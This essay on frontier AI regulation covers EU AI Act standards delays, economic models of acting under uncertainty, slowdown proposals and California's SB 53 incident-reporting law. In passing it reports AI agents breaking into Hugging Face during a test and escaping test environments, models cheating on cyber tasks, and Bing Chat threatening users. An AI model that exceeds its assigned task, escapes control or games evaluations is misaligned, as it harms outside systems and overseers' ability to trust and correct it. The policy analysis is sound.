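The European Union has the most experience writing AI standards to support a law. Its AI Act imposes requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and relies on standards for much of the technical detail. A company that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one that the European Commission has requested and accepted, is legally presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers.

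The Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these documents in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, and set a deadline of April 2025. *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a Council of the EU presentation to national governments, shows that the deadline later moved to August 2026, when the high-risk duties were due to start. The committee had participants from more than 20 countries, and the presentation lists difficulties including the complexity of the subject, the time needed for consensus and the many experts who had never drafted a standard.

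In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC took what they called an exceptional step. According to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft that did well in public consultation could skip the formal vote, and the drafters would deal with any remaining comments in the next edition. This saved time by allowing standards to be published with known objections unanswered.

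The first standard written to support the Act, EN 18286, still arrived 38 months after the original request. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to 12 July 2026. The European Commission then had to check that the standard reflected the law, as its *General FAQ* describes. Companies could rely on it from 14 October, 41 months after the request.

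EN 18286 sets out how a company should organise its quality management, as CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains. Quality management is one of the easier subjects to standardise, because other industries have had standards for it for decades. The standard on assessing and managing risk, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), was still a consultation draft in May 2026.

Governments were late as well. Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* reports that the Commission missed its February 2026 deadline for explaining which systems count as high-risk, and that several member states had yet to name an enforcement body. The Commission's November 2025 *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* would have linked the start of the duties to the availability of standards, but the final law, known as the AI Omnibus, set fixed dates.

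That law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), attributes the delay to standards and national authorities not being ready on time. Duties for systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in products that already have their own safety laws begin on 2 August 2028. The AI Act will therefore take full effect in 2028, seven years after the Commission proposed it (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025).

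The postponement did not cover the Act's separate duties for general-purpose models, which matter more for catastrophic risk. Providers of those models can rely on a code of practice instead of waiting for harmonised standards. But the delay to the high-risk duties shows the risk of a legislature setting a compliance date on the assumption that the technical work will be ready. Companies that had prepared for August 2026 got no benefit from being on time, and the people the duties were meant to protect have to wait.

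### What the arithmetic means

A quantity that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months. An international standard might take 36 months. In that time, a quantity that doubles every four months doubles nine times, growing 512-fold, and one that doubles every seven months grows about 35-fold.

| Process | Length in months | Growth if doubling takes 7 months | Growth if doubling takes 4 months |
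|---|---|---|---|
| Median US rule (Cato Institute) | 13 | 4-fold | 10-fold |
| Economically significant US rule (Public Citizen) | 30 | 20-fold | 180-fold |
| Typical international standard | 36 | 35-fold | 512-fold |
| First European AI Act standard, to adoption | 38 | 43-fold | 724-fold |
| Average OSHA standard | 93 | 10,000-fold | 10 million-fold |

AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete cyber tasks of about 16 minutes with 80 percent reliability. Growth of 35-fold would raise that to a little over nine hours, and growth of 512-fold to about 137 hours, or more than three working weeks. Either model would be very different from the one that existed when the drafters started. The OSHA row mainly shows that extending a short trend for nearly eight years is unreliable.

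A model that can complete tasks 512 times longer is not necessarily 512 times as dangerous. The time a task takes a person is only a rough measure of its difficulty for a model, since models fail at some tasks people do quickly and easily complete some that take people a long time. METR's original trend also came entirely from software and research tasks, and a model that improves at those may not improve equally at guiding someone through laboratory work.

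The risk also depends on how reliably a model completes each stage of an attack. If an attack has ten stages and the model succeeds at each one 80 percent of the time, it will complete all ten in only about 11 percent of attempts. If nobody is watching the target, the attacker can keep trying, and 20 independent attempts would give about a 90 percent chance of at least one success. In a defended network, an early failure may alert the staff and end the attack. AISI's ranges had no active defenders, and the model started with access to the network. Defenders can also use new models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers exploit them.

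Danger may also rise in steps. If a particular attack would take an expert 100 hours, a model whose time horizon grows from 16 minutes to nine hours may still be unable to do it alone. Those are about five doublings, and two doublings from 50 hours could matter far more. A regulator therefore cannot predict when a catastrophe will happen from a doubling time, even an accurate one.

### Faster and slower forecasts

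Forecasts of AI progress differ by decades. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that, if the trend held, AI could in 2027 be capable of tasks that take a person weeks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) set a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. If such a system sped up the work of building its successor, the doubling time could become shorter than any measured so far. Both companies know their systems better than outsiders do, but they have a commercial interest in impressive forecasts.

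In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. Its definition was demanding, requiring a system to outperform a professional in the top tenth of every mainly non-physical occupation. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave 2050, assuming that AGI arrives this century. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave 2047. The institute has warned that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

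Forecasts on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, fell in between. In July 2026 its forecasters expected "weakly general" AI in August 2028 and a system that met a stricter test in October 2032.

There is good evidence that AI is not yet sustaining its own acceleration. If AI were already speeding up its own development substantially, benchmark scores should have begun to rise faster. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into a single index, reported in September 2026 that the best score on the index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Its earlier estimate, with data to December 2025, was about 15.

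Direct tests of AI research have also had mixed results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent.

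This evidence could soon be out of date. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. The company used its own models to make that estimate, which is a reason for caution. If the estimate is roughly right, any effect on the speed of progress would show up mostly in models built after Epoch took its measurements.

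Even the slowest of these forecasts does not show that catastrophic risk is decades away, because the forecasters were asked about general intelligence. A model could help attack a power grid without being better than professionals at law, accounting and every other desk job. The slower forecasts are less reassuring about cyberattacks than about dangers that require an AI system to act with broad independence, such as by running a long project without human help.

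### Starting without knowing which forecast is right

If a government requested a new safety standard in December 2026 and it took 38 months, as the first European one did, the standard would be ready in February 2030. That is almost two years after OpenAI's target for an automated researcher, but 17 years before the superforecasters' median date for AGI. A regulator who waits to learn which date is right will be late if it is the earlier one, because the standard would still take 38 months after the wait.

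This is a reason to start setting up a new authority early while leaving its safety standards open. The authority needs legal powers, technical staff and secure access to models whether danger comes in 2028 or 2047, but it does not have to choose a pass mark for safety tests in its first year. If the slower forecasts prove right, the main loss is some money and attention, provided that the early rules are easy to change.

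If a danger arrives before rules can be made, a regulator needs powers it can use within weeks, but legal authority alone may not be enough. OSHA could issue emergency standards for urgent hazards, but GAO found that it issued none between 1983 and 2012 because it struggled to assemble the evidence the law required. An emergency power over AI would have the same weakness if officials had to prove a grave danger before using it, because current tests cannot yet provide that proof.

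## Should a regulator act before the evidence is in?

How much proof a regulator should need before acting depends partly on which mistake would be harder to undo. An unnecessary rule wastes money and delays useful products, and it may stay in force long after people recognize the mistake. A catastrophe that a rule could have prevented cannot be undone. Economists have studied such choices since the 1970s, mostly for environmental problems, and their conclusions depend heavily on what people would learn by waiting.

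### Two kinds of irreversibility

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered a government choosing whether to develop or preserve a piece of wild land. Development was permanent, but the government could still develop preserved land later, when it would know more about what each use was worth.

Suppose developing a piece of land yields 10 in each of two periods. Preserving it yields 8 in the first period and either 0 or 16 in the second, with equal odds. A government that compares averages expects 20 from developing and 16 from preserving, so it develops. But if it preserves the land for the first period and then learns the second-period value, it can develop if that value is 0 and keep preserving if it is 16. The second period is then worth 13 on average, for a total of 21. Without that information,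 the most the government could expect from the second period is 10, so the chance to learn before choosing is worth 3, which economists call an option value.

The result holds even though this government cares only about averages and doesn't dislike risk. But it depends on the information arriving whether or not the government develops the land. If people could learn what development was worth only by trying it, they would learn much less by preserving all the land.

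Both the harm from AI and the rules meant to prevent it can be hard to reverse. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, nobody can recall the copies. That is a reason to delay a release until people know more. But there is also reason to delay a law, because firms build their businesses around a statute and legislatures rarely reopen one. The value of keeping options open supports caution about both, so someone still has to judge whether the release or the law would be harder to reverse.

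Many dangers build up gradually instead of following from a single decision. In *Scientific Progress and Irreversibility* (2000), Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich asked whether people who expect better science should be more careful in the meantime. In their model, consumption adds to a stock, such as greenhouse gases, that may eventually cause damage. People who expect to know more can adjust later, which makes early consumption less worrying. But bad news would force them to cut back sharply, and people who fear that consume less now.

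For a common family of preferences, the prospect of better science justifies more early caution only if prudence is more than twice risk aversion. Risk aversion measures how much people dislike uncertain outcomes, and prudence measures how strongly uncertainty about the future makes them save. If *u* is the utility of consuming an amount *c*, risk aversion is −*u*″/*u*′ and prudence is −*u*‴/*u*″. When relative risk aversion is a constant γ, these equal γ/*c* and (γ + 1)/*c*, so the condition becomes γ < 1. Economists often assume γ is above 1, in which case the prospect of better science justifies less early caution. The case for early caution is stronger if people also cannot remove the pollution later. So expecting AI evaluations to improve is not, on its own, a reason to hurry or to wait.

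### Learning from years without a disaster

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman applied similar reasoning to technologies like generative AI. In their model, a new technology makes the economy grow faster but may turn out to have disastrous uses. After a disaster, some industries cannot switch back to the old technology, and the damage is greater if the new technology has become more capable. Nobody knows at first whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it seem less likely.

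An industry should adopt the technology once the immediate yearly gain exceeds μ × λ × η × *L*, where μ is the current probability that the technology is disastrous, λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster would arrive if it is, η is the chance that the industry could not switch back, and *L* is the value of everything it would then lose. As years pass without a disaster, μ falls and the gain from adopting grows. Industries therefore adopt one after another, starting with those where a disaster would do the least damage.

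In the paper's numerical example, μ starts at 20 percent, a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, and half the industries using the technology could not switch back. Damage ranges from one to five times an industry's output. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology raises growth from 2 to 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8 percent.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a better technology should spread more slowly because faster growth also makes the potential damage grow faster, while a short delay forgoes little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. They set the discount rate at 4 percent. At that rate, permanent damage that starts at 1 a year and grows with the technology has a present value of 1/(0.04 − 0.026), or about 71, in the slower case and 1/(0.04 − 0.038), or 500, in the faster one. The 60-year figure is therefore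 very sensitive to the discount rate, which economists have long disputed.

The paradox also disappears if the damage is smaller than the technology's benefits, because a faster-growing technology should then spread sooner. According to the paper, faster adoption could be best if regulation can prevent misuse. The paper also suggests that early adoption may help people learn how the technology could be misused or used safely, which could justify trying it in a few industries.

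A larger difficulty for frontier AI is the assumption that time without a disaster is evidence of safety. In the example, 20 years without a disaster would reduce μ from 20 percent to about 8 percent. That inference makes sense if the technology is either dangerous or not from the start, but developers replace frontier models within months, and a safe year with one model is weak evidence about a much more capable successor. Slow adoption also doesn't prevent harm during development, such as when agents taking part in a test broke into Hugging Face.

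In the model, firms adopt a technology too early when other people bear part of the damage, which is a clear reason to regulate. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing use of the technology or keeping it out of the most dangerous industries until people know more. Keeping a general-purpose AI model out of particular industries is hard, because a model released for one use can help with many others. Newsom's alternative to SB 1047 has the same problem.

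### A worked case

An example shows how the timing of the harm affects the choice. Suppose the risk has a 10 percent chance of being real and, if real, would cause harm of 1,000, perhaps in billions of dollars. A strict rule now would cost 60, including the benefits people would forgo, and would remove 80 percent of the harm, leaving 200. Its expected cost, including the remaining harm, is 60 + 0.1 × 200 = 80.

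The regulator can instead wait until it knows whether the risk is real. If the risk is not real, waiting costs nothing. If it is real, there is a probability *q* that the harm arrives before the regulator can act. Otherwise the regulator adopts an informed rule, which costs 60 and removes all the harm. The expected cost of waiting is therefore 0.1 × [1,000*q* + 60(1 − *q*)], or 6 + 94*q*.

The regulator can also spend 5 on preparation, such as hiring staff and obtaining legal powers, to respond faster. If preparation halves *q*, the expected cost is 11 + 47*q*.

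| Choice | Expected cost if *q* = 0.5 | Expected cost if *q* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rule now | 80 | 80 |
| Wait | 53 | 90.6 |
| Prepare, and *q* halves | 34.5 | 53.3 |
| Prepare, but *q* stays the same | 58 | 95.6 |

Waiting is better than the strict rule until *q* reaches about 0.79. Preparation that halves *q* is better than the strict rule at any *q*, and better than waiting once *q* exceeds about 0.11. But if preparation fails to shorten the response, it is the worst choice at *q* = 0.9, and the strict rule is the best. At that *q*, preparation is better than the strict rule only if it has at least a 37 percent chance of working.

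When the danger is close, halving *q* also takes much more than halving the response time. If a real danger has the same chance of striking each month until it does, a *q* of 0.9 means that the response takes about 2.3 times the average time until the harm arrives. Responding twice as fast would reduce *q* only to 0.68, and the expected cost of preparing would be 75, barely below that of the strict rule. To halve *q*, the regulator would have to cut its response time by about three quarters.

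The strict rule looks expensive partly because, in the example, its cost is permanent. If the regulator could repeal the rule on learning that the risk was not real, and so save half the cost, the expected cost would fall from 80 to 53, about the same as successful preparation at *q* = 0.9. Earlier action can therefore be justified when a rule is easy to repeal in practice as well as on paper.

The best policy also depends on the probability that the risk is real. With *q* at 0.9, waiting is best if that probability is below about 1.2 percent, the strict rule is best if it is above about 19 percent, and successful preparation is best in between. Two people who agree on all the economics could therefore recommend opposite policies because one thinks a catastrophe is much more likely than the other does.

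### Leaving it to the market

Adam Thierer, a libertarian policy analyst, defends what he calls permissionless innovation. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) describes this as an approach in which government would enforce existing laws and encourage voluntary standards but write no special rules for AI.

The best argument for this position is that governments have often regulated new technologies badly. Winter and Bullock, who don't share the position, think that excessive regulation of nuclear power probably led to hundreds of thousands of early deaths from air pollution. They also contrast the early internet, which succeeded with little US regulation, with a 1992 law on home audio recording that personal computers soon made obsolete. If AI brings large benefits, delaying it could do just as much harm. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years,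 and if he is right, the figure of 60 for a strict rule may be far too low.

In the worked case, permissionless innovation means waiting without preparing. That is the right choice if the harm is very unlikely or the regulator could respond before much of it occurred. Winter and Bullock object that people who want no new rules usually doubt, at least tacitly, that AI will become very powerful. Almost nobody thinks private individuals should be free to buy nuclear weapons, and an AI system of comparable military importance would also need some regulation.

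A defender could answer that nuclear weapons exist and such an AI system does not. That is a good argument against detailed rules for imagined systems. It is weaker for cyberattacks, because the relevant abilities already exist and existing criminal law mostly punishes attackers after the damage. It is also not a reason to refuse modest preparation. A regulator that waits unprepared is more likely to write a clumsy rule in a hurry, which is what libertarians most want to avoid.

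### Requiring proof of safety

The precautionary principle comes in strong and weak forms. Under the strong form, nobody may do something that might endanger the public until they prove it is safe. Current evaluations cannot prove that a frontier model is safe, so in practice the strong form would ban new ones for the foreseeable future. Winter and Bullock call the strong form bad policy because it ignores the harm regulation can do. A ban might, for example, delay a system that could have helped stop a pandemic.

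Defenders of the precautionary principle have a better argument when the harm would be total. In *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), Nassim Taleb and colleagues limit the principle's strong form to risks of ruin, meaning global, irreversible harm. People cannot treat these risks like ordinary losses, because repeatedly taking even a small one makes ruin likely. A 1 percent chance of extinction each year amounts to a 63 percent chance over a century. Some scholars treat extinction as an infinite loss, so even a tiny chance of it would outweigh any finite benefit.

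Winter and Bullock reply that the benefits might also be infinite, since AI could prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. They add that authoritarian states would continue the research if democracies stopped. If both choices carry some chance of infinite loss, both expected losses are infinite, and the regulator has to compare probabilities again. Delay still differs from extinction, because a society can usually adopt a beneficial technology later, although people suffer in the meantime, whereas extinction is permanent. But most of the harms in frontier AI laws are far smaller than extinction. Society could recover from the $500 million cyberattack that SB 1047 counted as critical harm, so the argument from ruin does not justify banning every model that might enable one.

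In its weak form, the precautionary principle means only that uncertainty is no excuse for inaction. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a 1992 United Nations conference, applies it to threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage, where a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The European Union's version also requires officials to weigh the costs of acting against the costs of not acting. Winter and Bullock note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI invokes it.

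Critics can fairly complain that the weak form of the precautionary principle gives little guidance. In the worked case, a regulator could cite it to support either the strict rule or preparation, and would still have to do the hard calculation of which measures are cost-effective. But it does rule out the common argument that nobody should regulate until someone has proved the danger, which is useful when the harm may come before the proof.

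### Preparing without heavy rules

Winter and Bullock call their own proposal radical optionality. Governments would avoid heavy regulation for now but build the capacity to regulate well if it became necessary. They start from four assumptions:

1. AI could transform society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, and systems that powerful might arrive within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, or how best to govern them.
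3. A technology with such military importance will eventually need some government oversight.
4. Governments will need years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they cannot wait until the systems exist.

They recommend measures including reporting duties, model testing, whistleblower protection and the recruitment of experts. They call the proposal radical because they think governments should spend almost without limit on it. They argue that even a measure with a 95 percent chance of being useless would be worth the money if it had a 5 percent chance of helping a transition on this scale go well.

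Libertarians worry that a regulator with new powers will find reasons to use them. Bullock (2026) admits that he cannot rule this out. But he expects AI companies to benefit from a capable government too, because without one, a sudden public demand for regulation might produce badly designed rules. He also points out that duties to share information are harder to abuse than a power to ban models. These replies are reasonable for the specific measures he recommends, but less so for an open-ended grant of authority.

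A more serious objection is that preparation may not make the government respond much faster. Winter and Bullock leave out a large expansion of emergency powers because governments could abuse them. They cite the dispute between the US Department of War and Anthropic, in which they think the government appeared to use wartime powers to punish a company for a lawful position in contract negotiations. They also note that Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023. An agency with excellent staff and detailed reports could therefore recognise a danger at once and still have to wait for Congress. In the worked case, that agency would have spent 5 and left *q* almost unchanged.

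The best remedy is probably a narrow power that the legislature grants in advance, for a defined danger and a limited time. It would be less open to abuse than a general emergency power and would let the agency act on what it learned. Winter and Bullock want agencies to have flexible authority, but their list of measures covers gathering information in much more detail than the power to stop a dangerous release.

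Another charge is that preparation suits the industry because it costs companies little and postpones rules that would cost them more. Winter and Bullock present industry support as an advantage. They note that OpenAI and Anthropic suggested changes to a proposed federal reporting rule but did not object to its basic idea, and they describe the rule's burden as roughly five companies each sending an email every few months.

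That support proves little, because in the worked case companies would support preparation whether or not it worked. Suppose companies pay the full cost of any rule but bear only a tenth of the harm, and taxpayers fund the preparation. At *q* = 0.9, the companies' expected cost is 62 under the strict rule and 9.6 under preparation that fails completely, even though failed preparation is the worst choice for society.

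A government should therefore judge preparation by whether it shortens the response, which officials could measure in exercises, and should decide beforehand what would make it stop waiting and act. Preparation can still be right, since a policy can be good for both the companies and the public. The essay's announcement also acknowledges that security and innovation sometimes conflict and that some safety measures have real costs. Winter and Bullock argue for policies that avoid this conflict, but their argument cannot show that those policies will be enough.

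### How high to set the bar for evidence

The worked case assumes that a regulator who waits will learn the truth. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) dispute this in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, arguing that if governments demand strong evidence before making any rules, much of that evidence may never appear.

Companies hold most of the information and choose what to publish. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat, an AI assistant for web browsing, sometimes threatened its users. Casper and colleagues complain that Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what caused it. Companies also have a reason not to write dangers down, because opposing lawyers can use the documents in court. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) adds that the scientists and companies best placed to discover a technology's harms often disagree with regulators about how far to develop it,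 so they have little incentive to report their beliefs honestly.

If waiting reveals a real danger only half the time, and the regulator imposes no rule when the danger goes undetected, the expected loss from waiting at *q* = 0.5 rises from 53 to 76.5. This removes most of the advantage of waiting over the strict rule.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print a nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that weak evidence can justify postponing substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because requiring developers to register models, assess risks and report incidents would produce the missing evidence.

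Casper and colleagues think that some calls for more evidence are tactics for delay. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies used such calls to postpone regulation for years. The recent calls they criticise include *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), in which Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers asked for a high standard of evidence before any "highly committal" policy. Casper and colleagues found that five of the seventeen had company ties that the article did not disclose.

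Undisclosed interests are a good reason to check an argument carefully, but they don't refute it. The comparison with tobacco is also imperfect. The US Surgeon General had concluded by 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, so the industry was disputing strong evidence. For many catastrophic AI risks, though, the evidence is thin, and a researcher can honestly say so.

The two sides disagree less in practice than in their rhetoric. Bommasani and his co-authors wanted strong evidence for policies that commit a government heavily, and most process rules commit it to little. Developers may still object that these duties are a burden and could lead to heavier regulation. Casper and colleagues reply that leading companies have already promised to do much of this work, and that heavier rules would follow only if policymakers found the new information persuasive. The first reply is weaker for smaller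 firms, which have made no such promises. The second is convincing, because a government that refuses to collect information for fear of what it might show is no longer basing policy on evidence.

After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, his working group took up the same question. In its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue that evidence should include more than harms that have already happened. Medicine can often rely on randomised trials, but they think AI evaluation is too immature for policymakers to insist on one kind of proof. They would also use simulations, adversarial testing and comparisons with other industries. They point out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause great harm.

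Physicists could make that prediction because they had a well-tested theory of nuclear reactions, but AI researchers have no comparable theory of what a new model will do. A broad idea of evidence also makes it easier to choose convenient comparisons, such as tobacco for someone who wants regulation or nuclear power for someone who opposes it. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that no two cases match exactly and say they are not suggesting that AI companies share the motives of tobacco companies. They also discuss cases in which they think regulation worked well, such as seat belts and building codes, but much more briefly.

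Unreliable evidence can still be worth using. Suppose that simulations and past cases would give early warning of 80 percent of real dangers but would also raise a false alarm for 20 percent of unreal ones. A warning would raise the probability that the risk is real from 10 percent to only 31 percent, so more than two thirds of warnings would be false. Acting on them would still be right if *q* is 0.9, because a regulator who imposes the strict rule after a warning and otherwise waits has an expected cost of about 50, compared with 80 for imposing the rule at once and 90.6 for simply waiting. This holds only if the warning comes before the harm and the regulator knows roughly how often the warnings are wrong, and AI evaluators mostly lack such figures.

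### Slowing down to gain time

A government could also try to delay the danger, which would lower *q* without requiring a faster response. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei called on the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety work could catch up. He had declined to sign a 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, he explained that models at the time were too weak to act coherently in the world or carry out significant cyberattacks.

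The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that two developments had changed the co-founder's mind. AI was helping to build its own successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown how far agents could go beyond their assigned task. He thought that within six to twelve months, more capable agents behaving similarly might cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He believed that slowing down could greatly reduce the risk if it gave safety researchers "even an extra year or two". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that governments then seek wider international coordination. He did not want to stop the training of new models.

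In his November follow-up, Amodei rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. In his view, people can change the probability of 0.1 in the worked case, and a slowdown might reduce it as well as *q*. Even without that benefit, a slowdown that halved *q* from 0.9 would save 42.3 compared with waiting. If successful preparation had already halved *q*, a second halving would save about 21, so adding a slowdown would be worthwhile only if it cost less than that.

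Slowing AI development could increase the total risk if it doesn't lead to better safety research. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates the danger of operating an existing model from the danger of creating a more capable one. Slower progress does not by itself make creating a new model safer, and it adds months in which the existing model can do harm.

Gan estimates how productive safety research would need to be in a scenario where the last stage of AI development takes 18 months at full speed. Society wants to keep the monthly risk of losing control of AI below about 1 percent, and can delay development by at most 12 months before a rival catches up. Safety research would have to cut the danger of the final model to about one fifty-seventh of what it would otherwise be. If research is less than 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can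 meet both limits.

In one plan that is close to the best possible, the developer first puts all its computing power into safety research. Its computing power grows in the meantime, so it can then follow its normal development schedule using a smaller share. At the lowest productivity for which this plan works, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 8 percent, and customers lose 13 percent of the value they would have had from five years of AI services. These figures are illustrative, not forecasts. They rest on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very rapid progress, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger.

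Some critics think Amodei's proposal serves his company. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto mentions the view that the proposal was marketing before Anthropic's expected stock market listing, and notes that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier. Limits that also held back their competitors could protect that position. A counterargument is that limits on the most capable models bind the leaders first and give others time to catch up. Whether that happens depends on how the limits work, so a government should not let the leading companies write them alone.

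In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project argues that Dario Amodei's proposal is too weak, because making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed, the country would resume as slowly as it could without losing to China. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He believes that companies can build AI safely and that authoritarian states must not build it first.

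Much of this dispute is about how productive safety research is, which neither man can measure. But the AI Futures Project's estimates, as reported by Gan, also raise a problem for Amodei's more modest plan. They suggest that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, which would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped completely. An American slowdown that gained two years would therefore probably need either China's cooperation or a much longer lead. Amodei hopes to lengthen the lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips. This would make a slowdown safer for the United States, but it could also make an agreement with China harder to reach. According to Alberto, the Chinese newspaper Global Times described his proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI development.

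## How can regulators obtain the evidence they lack?

Frontier developers know far more about their models than any government does. They have test results they never publish and records of what went wrong during internal use, and their safety staff have doubts they share only privately. Casper and colleagues argued that process rules could reveal some of this information, and California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that try to do so. The US and British governments also test models themselves. These measures differ in what they reveal, who sees it and how soon, so some help evaluation science much more than others.

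### What developers must publish

The California Legislature acted first with *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose combined revenue with their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The bill treats a single incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve a model that gave expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

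SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including how it sets capability thresholds, uses outside evaluators, protects its model weights and manages the risks of using its own models internally. The law lets each company choose its approach. A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and explain why it made the changes. When a large developer releases a model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

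Publishing safety frameworks helps because outsiders can then criticise them. Kasirzadeh could find six problems in Anthropic's first framework only because Anthropic had chosen to publish it. Researchers can now compare the frameworks of all the large developers and see how each one changes. For example, a company that raises a capability threshold has to explain why.

The published test results are less useful. SB 1047 would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, while SB 53 requires only summaries. A reader might learn from a summary that a model failed a virology test, but not how hard the testers tried to elicit its best work. If they made little effort, the failure is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability. Developers may also redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, though they must describe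 what they removed and why. They can publish the summary on the same day they release the model, which is too late for outside critics to influence the release.

Only the attorney general can sue, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company with the full set of duties.

### Reports that only the state sees

Some evidence is too sensitive to publish, so SB 53 also requires confidential reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send a summary of any assessment it has made of the catastrophic risk from using its models internally. Officials could learn from these reports about dangers that arise before release, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. But the law gives the office no power to inspect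 a company or demand the data behind a summary, so officials learn only about the risks that the company chooses to assess.

Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The definition covers four kinds of event:

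1. Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

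This definition may leave out the incidents that would teach regulators most. The Hugging Face attack is not known to have injured anyone and fell far short of a catastrophe, so the first three categories would not apply. The fourth might apply, because the test was about hacking, not deception. But OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that the agents disobeyed the company without deceiving it. California's public records law exempts incident reports, so the public cannot use it to find out whether OpenAI filed one.

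After AI agents escaped their test environments at several organisations, Mackenzie Arnold of the legal research group LawAI said that voluntary reports from AI companies had "proven insufficient". He called for mandatory incident reporting, the ability to investigate serious cases, and a clearer view of how companies use models internally. California's SB 53 already requires some reporting, so the main gaps there are the narrow definition of an incident and the lack of investigators.

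Widening the definition to include every deceptive act would overwhelm the office with trivial reports. AISI found that models cheated in roughly 8 to 14 percent of runs on its cyber tasks. If companies instead had to report any unauthorised action against systems outside their own, the rule would have covered the Hugging Face attack but not most of the cheating.

The law's first year has produced little official evidence about how well it works. Its duties began on 1 January 2026, but the Office of Emergency Services does not have to produce its first summary of incidents until 1 January 2027. That summary will contain only anonymised totals. A total of zero could mean that nothing serious happened, that the law's definition of an incident excluded what did happen, or that companies failed to report incidents. Until the summary is published, the public can judge the law mainly by the frameworks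 and model reports that companies have published.

### New York and Illinois

Illinois and New York have adopted versions of California's law, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats as a common template. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

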